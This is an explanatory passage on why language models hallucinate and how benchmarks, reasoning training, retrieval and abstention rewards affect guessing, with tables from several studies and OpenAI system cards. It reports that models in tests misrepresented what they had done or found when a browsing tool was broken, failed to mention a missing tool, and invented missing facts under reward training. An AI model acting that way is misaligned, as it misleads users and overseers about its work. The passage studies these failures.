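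The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses language models to rate answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair answer with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An answer with invented facts can therefore score higher than an abstention even on this benchmark.

Developers use scores on the main tests to choose training data and methods, so Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination test won't change much while those tests still reward guessing. Their survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in current models it causes.

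### Stating the penalty in the question

One proposal is to keep the existing tests but state the scoring rule in each question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one.

Researchers gave four models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first without a scoring rule and then with one. The rule stated how much credit an abstention would earn, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The researchers also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

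Each pair of figures in this table shows the result without and then with the consistency check. Scores are points per hundred questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding could shift them by a percentage point.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
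| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

(The article names GPT-5, but the instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, name GPT-5.2.)

Without a stated rule, the check avoided roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer it lost, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would show only the loss. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, which would give a developer a reason to adopt it. At a penalty of 0, the gains came from having the model pick the better of its two answers, because abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers aren't penalized.

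Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 2 points without the rule and 22 with it. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A calibrated model avoids this by answering only when its chance of being right justifies the risk, as with the 90% threshold in the example above. With one exception, these models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

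The experiment also directly measures needless abstention. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. By abstaining, it had therefore missed about 6 right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. Abstaining had also made it look less knowledgeable than the older o4-mini, which got 20.6% right without a rule but only 20.2% when told to guess.

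Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, so a model that behaves well when given one may still guess in ordinary use. Their scoring also has only three outcomes, so it gives no special credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

### Whether reasoning training encourages guessing

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Two studies in 2025 found that this training made models less likely to abstain.

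In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Over 35,000 of the questions call for abstention. One is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining, and so does pointing out a false premise. The main measure is how often a model abstains on the questions that call for it.

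To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained for. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the problem. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

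A third comparison suggests that the reward is a cause of guessing. Tülu 3 is publicly available in versions from each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and on human preferences mostly improved abstention but worsened it on questions with missing details. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

The reasoning models had often detected the problem, as their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more unwarranted abstentions.

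Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on competition mathematics, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Every model became less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

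The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for abstaining on those. In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model must use the average of the rest to work out which number was erased. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while the model trained on unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

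The new mixture raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 8% to 85% on the word problems and from 9% to 99% on factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and didn't change on a harder set of 500 problems. The smallest model hardly improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their tests can't establish this. All the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every one would have scored 100%. The models were trained to spot defective questions, but they still earned no reward for abstaining on answerable problems, even those that were too hard for them.

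Later results show that reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. In the HalluHard experiment on obscure and invented items, GPT-5.2-thinking abstained more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but DeepSeek's models abstained less with reasoning. Fan and colleagues suggest that more effective reasoning makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. Different training rewards could explain the difference equally well, since the three-way reward taught models to abstain through the same kind of reinforcement learning.

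Current models can still guess more at higher effort. On AA-Omniscience in late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon answered a larger share of all questions wrongly at high effort than at medium effort.

### Whether people would leave an assistant that declines

Companies may also fear losing customers. In 2025, the researcher Wei Xing argued that people used to confident answers to almost anything would quickly abandon an assistant that often declined to answer. He added that estimating uncertainty takes more computation, because the model has to consider several possible answers. With millions of queries a day, he argued, this would greatly raise the cost of running the service.

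The first part of the argument has some support. Users notice an abstention at once but may never notice a wrong answer, so a company that makes its assistant more cautious risks losing users to a rival whose assistant guesses. In the experiment with medical questions, first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, but people who give a product a lower rating may well keep using it.

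How often an assistant would have to decline also depends on what people ask. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. If a model had a 95% chance of being right on each of 90 out of 100 everyday questions and a 35% chance on each of the other 10, it would decline only those 10 with a 50% threshold.

Çıtak (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to reply "I don't know" after the move to GPT-5, and that users were sharing examples on social media. This shows that a major company was willing to release such a model, but not how customers responded. In the broadcasters' 2025 study of news answers, popular assistants declined only about one question in 200. Xing's prediction about an assistant that often declines therefore remains largely untested.

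An assistant can also express doubt and still answer. Mark Steyvers, who led one of the experiments on how people interpret confidence, argues in an article from UC Irvine (2025) that developers can train models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty.

The objection about computing costs applies mainly to methods that sample several answers for each question. The consistency check, for example, needs two answers and a comparison. The whole SimpleQA experiment cost $2,778.56, or about three cents per question under each scoring rule, including grading. At that rate, a free service with millions of queries a day would face a large expense. Training a model to abstain moves most of this cost to the training stage, and abstaining can save money when it replaces a long answer.

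### An OpenAI employee's defence of GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, critics pointed to its 86% guess rate on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same article ranks GPT-5.5 first on Artificial Analysis' overall index, which shows that a model can top a headline ranking despite a poor result on guessing.

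An OpenAI employee replied on the discussion site Hacker News with what they called "a few biased defenses". The first was that the test runs without web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. This is a fair point about everyday use, but a model that guesses readily may also guess when a search fails.

The employee also objected that the test gives no credit for a partial hedge such as "I think it's X, but I'm not sure". This is a real limitation, and Kalai and colleagues concede that their own scoring shares it. But it would explain GPT-5.5's poor result only if the model hedged its wrong answers more often than its rivals did, and the post gave no evidence of that. The test also doesn't mark a model wrong for asking the user to clarify a question, even if the model would invent an answer afterwards. This could favour some models, but the post didn't show that it did here.

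OpenAI's models have reportedly improved substantially on an internal test built from ChatGPT conversations that had previously led to hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, based on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because they included more claims.

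The employee added that people should check anything important whenever a model's hallucination rate is above 1%. This is sensible advice, but many people don't follow it. Futurism describes experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania found that people tended to accept ChatGPT's answers even when the answers were wrong. Checking also takes longer when more answers are false.

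The post noted that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, but it also answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Opus 4.7 guessed on only 36% of the questions it didn't get right, so its error rate could not have been above 36% even if it had known none of the answers. High accuracy doesn't require as much guessing as GPT-5.5 did, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later guessed far less than its predecessor with no loss of accuracy.

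## What happens when search, context and abstention are combined

Search, context and abstention depend on one another. Search results fill the context window, which limits how much evidence the model can compare at once. OpenAI's 128,000-token limit for web search, for example, leaves room for about 20 searches of the same length as the one about Claude Shannon. An assistant in everyday use can usually search the web, so training it to admit uncertainty matters most when a search fails and it must either guess or say it doesn't know.

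### One question in four cases

Suppose a user asks what year a small town's footbridge opened. In the simplest case, the model can recall the year from its training and answer at once. A search would only add time and a small risk of picking up a wrong date.

If the model can't produce the year from its training, a web search may find a council page that gives it. The model then only has to read the page correctly, which is easy if the page is a short notice and harder if the date is deep in a long planning report.

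The search may instead return pages about the bridge that don't give its opening year. One mentions a planning application from 1987 and another a repainting in 1994. The search has given the model two plausible years to choose from. It should search again and, if that fails, say that it couldn't find the opening year. It can still report that the bridge was standing by 1994.

Finally, the town may have planned the bridge but never built it, so no year is right. If a page reports that the council cancelled the project, the model can correct the user. Without such a page, the search results look much the same as when the answer exists but the search missed it. The model can then accurately say "I couldn't find this", but "there is no such bridge" would be another guess.

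The model's input doesn't indicate in advance which case applies, so the model has to estimate whether it can answer from its training, whether the text contains the answer, and whether another search is worthwhile.

### Related text without the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied how models behave when retrieved text is relevant but incomplete. They call a text sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible, definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the Room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains what a 404 error means is closely related but insufficient.

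The definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because a system answering a live question doesn't have it. A sufficient text can therefore be false. The CERN passage is an example, since the story about Room 404 is a legend. Contradictory text counts as insufficient unless it gives a way to resolve the contradiction.

To apply the definition automatically, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions it would need to answer, answer each from the text, and then decide whether the text met the definition. Its labels matched the human ones on 93% of 115 difficult examples, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the reference answer.

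The text was often insufficient. FreshQA asks about changing facts and uses web pages that people selected by hand, and about 77% of its texts were sufficient. The share was only about 45% for MuSiQue and 44% for HotpotQA. Raising the limit on text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens increased these shares modestly, and raising it to 10,000 had almost no effect, since a longer context doesn't help if the retrieved pages lack the answer.

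The table shows how four models did on the 115 labelled examples, 63 of which had sufficient text. The remaining responses were abstentions.

| Model | Sufficient text: right | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: right | Insufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 3% | 10% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 10% | 40% |
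| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 25% | 10% | 35% |

Claude was very reliable when the text contained the answer but gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions when the text didn't. GPT-4o's error rate was about the same in both cases. The samples are small, so differences of about 15 points between models could be due to chance.

Adding text also made models abstain less. Across one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o barely changed. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents let the models answer more questions correctly, but the new wrong answers are worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly when the text was insufficient to answer them. That comparison probably overstates the effect, since the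 first figure covers all the questions and the second only those for which retrieval had failed, which are likely to be harder.

Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident. The text may also supply wrong candidate answers, like the two years in the footbridge example. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Deciding when to answer

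A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the three larger sets of questions, the leading models were right 35–62% of the time even with insufficient text. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the text supplied a missing fact that they could combine with others to reach the answer. Some questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, were also easy to guess.

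Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. A simple statistical model, a logistic regression, uses both to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong, and the system withholds the answer if that chance is too high. With invented weights, the estimate could be

1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 3*q* − *s*)))

where *q* is the model's confidence and *s* is 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise. If the developer accepts a 30% chance of error, the model needs a confidence of about 62% to answer from sufficient text and 95% to answer without it. A model that is nearly certain can still answer from memory after a failed search.

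Adding the label to the confidence estimate usually gave higher accuracy on attempted questions than using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. The gain was over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18% right overall, the label didn't help. The method works with models whose weights a developer can't change, but it needs a second model to read the text. For openly available models, it also needed 20 sampled answers per question to estimate confidence.

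Training the model itself to abstain made the results worse. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 questions whose text was insufficient. On MuSiQue, abstentions fell from 12% to 2% and wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. One possible reason is that the other 1,600 examples taught the model to answer whether or not it could. The researchers also kept the version with the most right answers, which favours versions that abstain less.

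A system could also use the sufficiency label to decide whether to search again. Joren and colleagues propose this but didn't test it.

### Rewarding a search agent for abstaining

Search agents such as Search-R1 earn a point only for a right answer, so training encourages them to make up an answer when a search fails. In July 2026, researchers at City University of Hong Kong and Alibaba described a remedy called abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL) in *To Answer or to Abstain*.

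When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a small fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, without first teaching it to search, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. The likely cause is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward of 0.05 therefore favours abstaining as strongly as a reward of 1, and a model that can't yet search well produces many such groups.

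AWA-RL sets a different reward for each question. Before this training, the researchers measure *p*, the share of attempts in which a version of the agent that never abstains gets the question right. The starting reward for abstaining is then

1 − max(*p*, 0.05)^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A smaller γ lowers the reward and so encourages the agent to keep trying. With γ at 1, abstaining has the higher expected reward when *p* is below 50%. With γ at 0.2, this threshold falls to about 25%.

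The reward for abstaining also changes during training. The same formula predicts how often the agent should abstain across a batch of questions, and the reward falls if the agent abstains more often than that and rises if it abstains less often. For a question with a *p* of 10% and a γ of 0.2, the reward starts at 0.37 points. If the agent abstains on 60% of the batch when the formula predicts 30%, the reward drops to about −0.22, below the 0 points for a wrong answer, so the agent no longer benefits from always abstaining.

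In the main experiment, the agent first learned from 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches, then through reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. The table shows average results on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
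| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With the adaptive reward and γ at 0.2, the agent gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and about 2 fewer right ones. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, it gave 4 more right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones. The advantage was much smaller at the cautious end. With γ at 1, the agent gave 2 more right answers than with a fixed reward of 0.6, but also 2 more wrong ones.

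The researchers call 0.2 the best abstention reward because it gives the highest harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, 0.585 compared with 0.556 for no reward. That measure favours answering over abstaining. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a reward of 1 is better, with a net score of 30 points per hundred questions instead of 25.

The adaptive reward also prevented collapse in the agent that had no examples to learn from. With γ at 0.2, that agent answered 46% of questions correctly and abstained on 25%. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a much less predictable effect. When they made up 30% of the data, an agent without examples abstained on 52% of the test questions, while one that had started from examples abstained on 2%.

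These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model searching Wikipedia. The test questions all have answers, so the results don't show whether the agent would handle questions that have none, such as the one about the footbridge that was never built. The researchers also warn that an agent trained this way may abstain more on subjects that its training text covers poorly, such as minority cultures, and so give some users less information.

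### Error rates in everyday use

Companies release assistants with search, long context windows and abstention training all in place. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims and checked them. People agreed with its verdicts on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the automatic grader tended to have caught more real errors. These are OpenAI's results:

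| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5-thinking replaced o3, and the faster GPT-5-main replaced GPT-4o. The last column helps show whether a model improved by saying less. By these figures, GPT-5-thinking made roughly 0.3 wrong claims per answer, compared with about 1.1 for o3. Correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so saying less can explain little of that improvement. GPT-5-main made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o, but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, so its answers were more reliable partly because they contained less.

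OpenAI also tested its models with a broken browsing tool. GPT-5-thinking misrepresented what it had done or found in 11% of responses, compared with 61% for o3. OpenAI had rewarded the newer model for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

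A user's instructions can override a model's training to admit uncertainty. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers about missing images, partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed the format instead of abstaining.

On everyday prompts, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2 Thinking the same as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current news. Aigazine, a news site, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong overall, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. If those figures are right, GPT-5 Thinking's measured rate fell from 4.5% in August 2025 to 1.1% in December. Different prompts, a different grader or an update to the model could explain the drop, so absolute rates from different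 system cards aren't comparable.

OpenAI's more recent announcements mostly compare each model with the one before it, on prompts chosen to be difficult. The table combines figures from the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement, the GPT-6 Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT.

| Model | Compared with | High-stakes prompts | Conversations users had flagged for errors |
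|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer false claims | 37.3% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | error rates over 60% lower | error rates about 30% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | error rates about 60% lower | error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | "substantially fewer" errors |

High-stakes prompts concern subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The GPT-5.6 figures cover the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. For Astra, OpenAI counted answers with any error and, separately, how often the model repeated the mistake a user had flagged. OpenAI says these conversations are meant to be hard, so the error rates on them are much higher than in normal use.

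Rakt (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol vient de sortir*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, released later in September, makes half as many errors. The meaning of such a figure depends on whether it counts false claims or answers containing an error. If errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, has about a 40% chance of containing an error, as does an answer with 12 or 13 claims at 4% each. This is why GPT-5.5's claims became clearly more accurate while almost as many of its answers contained an error. Shorter answers can also reduce the number of false claims, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as "tighter".

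On high-stakes prompts, successive reductions of 52.5% and 60% would leave GPT-5.6 Sol with about a fifth of GPT-5.3 Instant's errors. This estimate assumes that OpenAI used the same prompts, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant in both comparisons, but it updated that model at least twice between them.

### Why the totals can't be divided among the methods

These comparisons don't show how much search, context or abstention contributed, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) describes a November version of GPT-6.2 Sol with gains in web research, image understanding and instruction following. Any fall in its error rate could come from better searching, better reading or knowledge learned in training. The effect of abstention is particularly hard to measure because these error rates don't count abstentions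 separately.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't give each method one fixed share of the credit, because the benefit of each depends on the others. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions wrongly from memory. Search finds the answer to 85 of them, and the model misreads 5% of those. On the other 15, it guesses wrongly 60% of the time. Abstention training makes it decline half of the questions it would otherwise get wrong by guessing, but doesn't prevent misreading. These invented figures give the following numbers of wrong answers:

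| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without abstention training | 40 | 13 |
| With abstention training | 20 | 9 |

Search alone removes 27 of the 40 errors, and abstention training alone removes 20. Together they remove 31, fewer than the sum of their separate effects, because search lets the model answer many of the questions on which it would have abstained. If the developer adds abstention training after search, it removes only 4 more errors, which makes it look far less useful than if it had come first.

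To measure these effects, a company would have to test the same model with and without search, with short and long context limits, and with and without abstention training. It would have to count correct answers, abstentions and errors for each of the eight combinations. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 with browsing on and off cover one of the three comparisons. Outside researchers can also turn search on and off and vary how much text they give the model, but only the developer can train a second copy without the rewards for abstaining.
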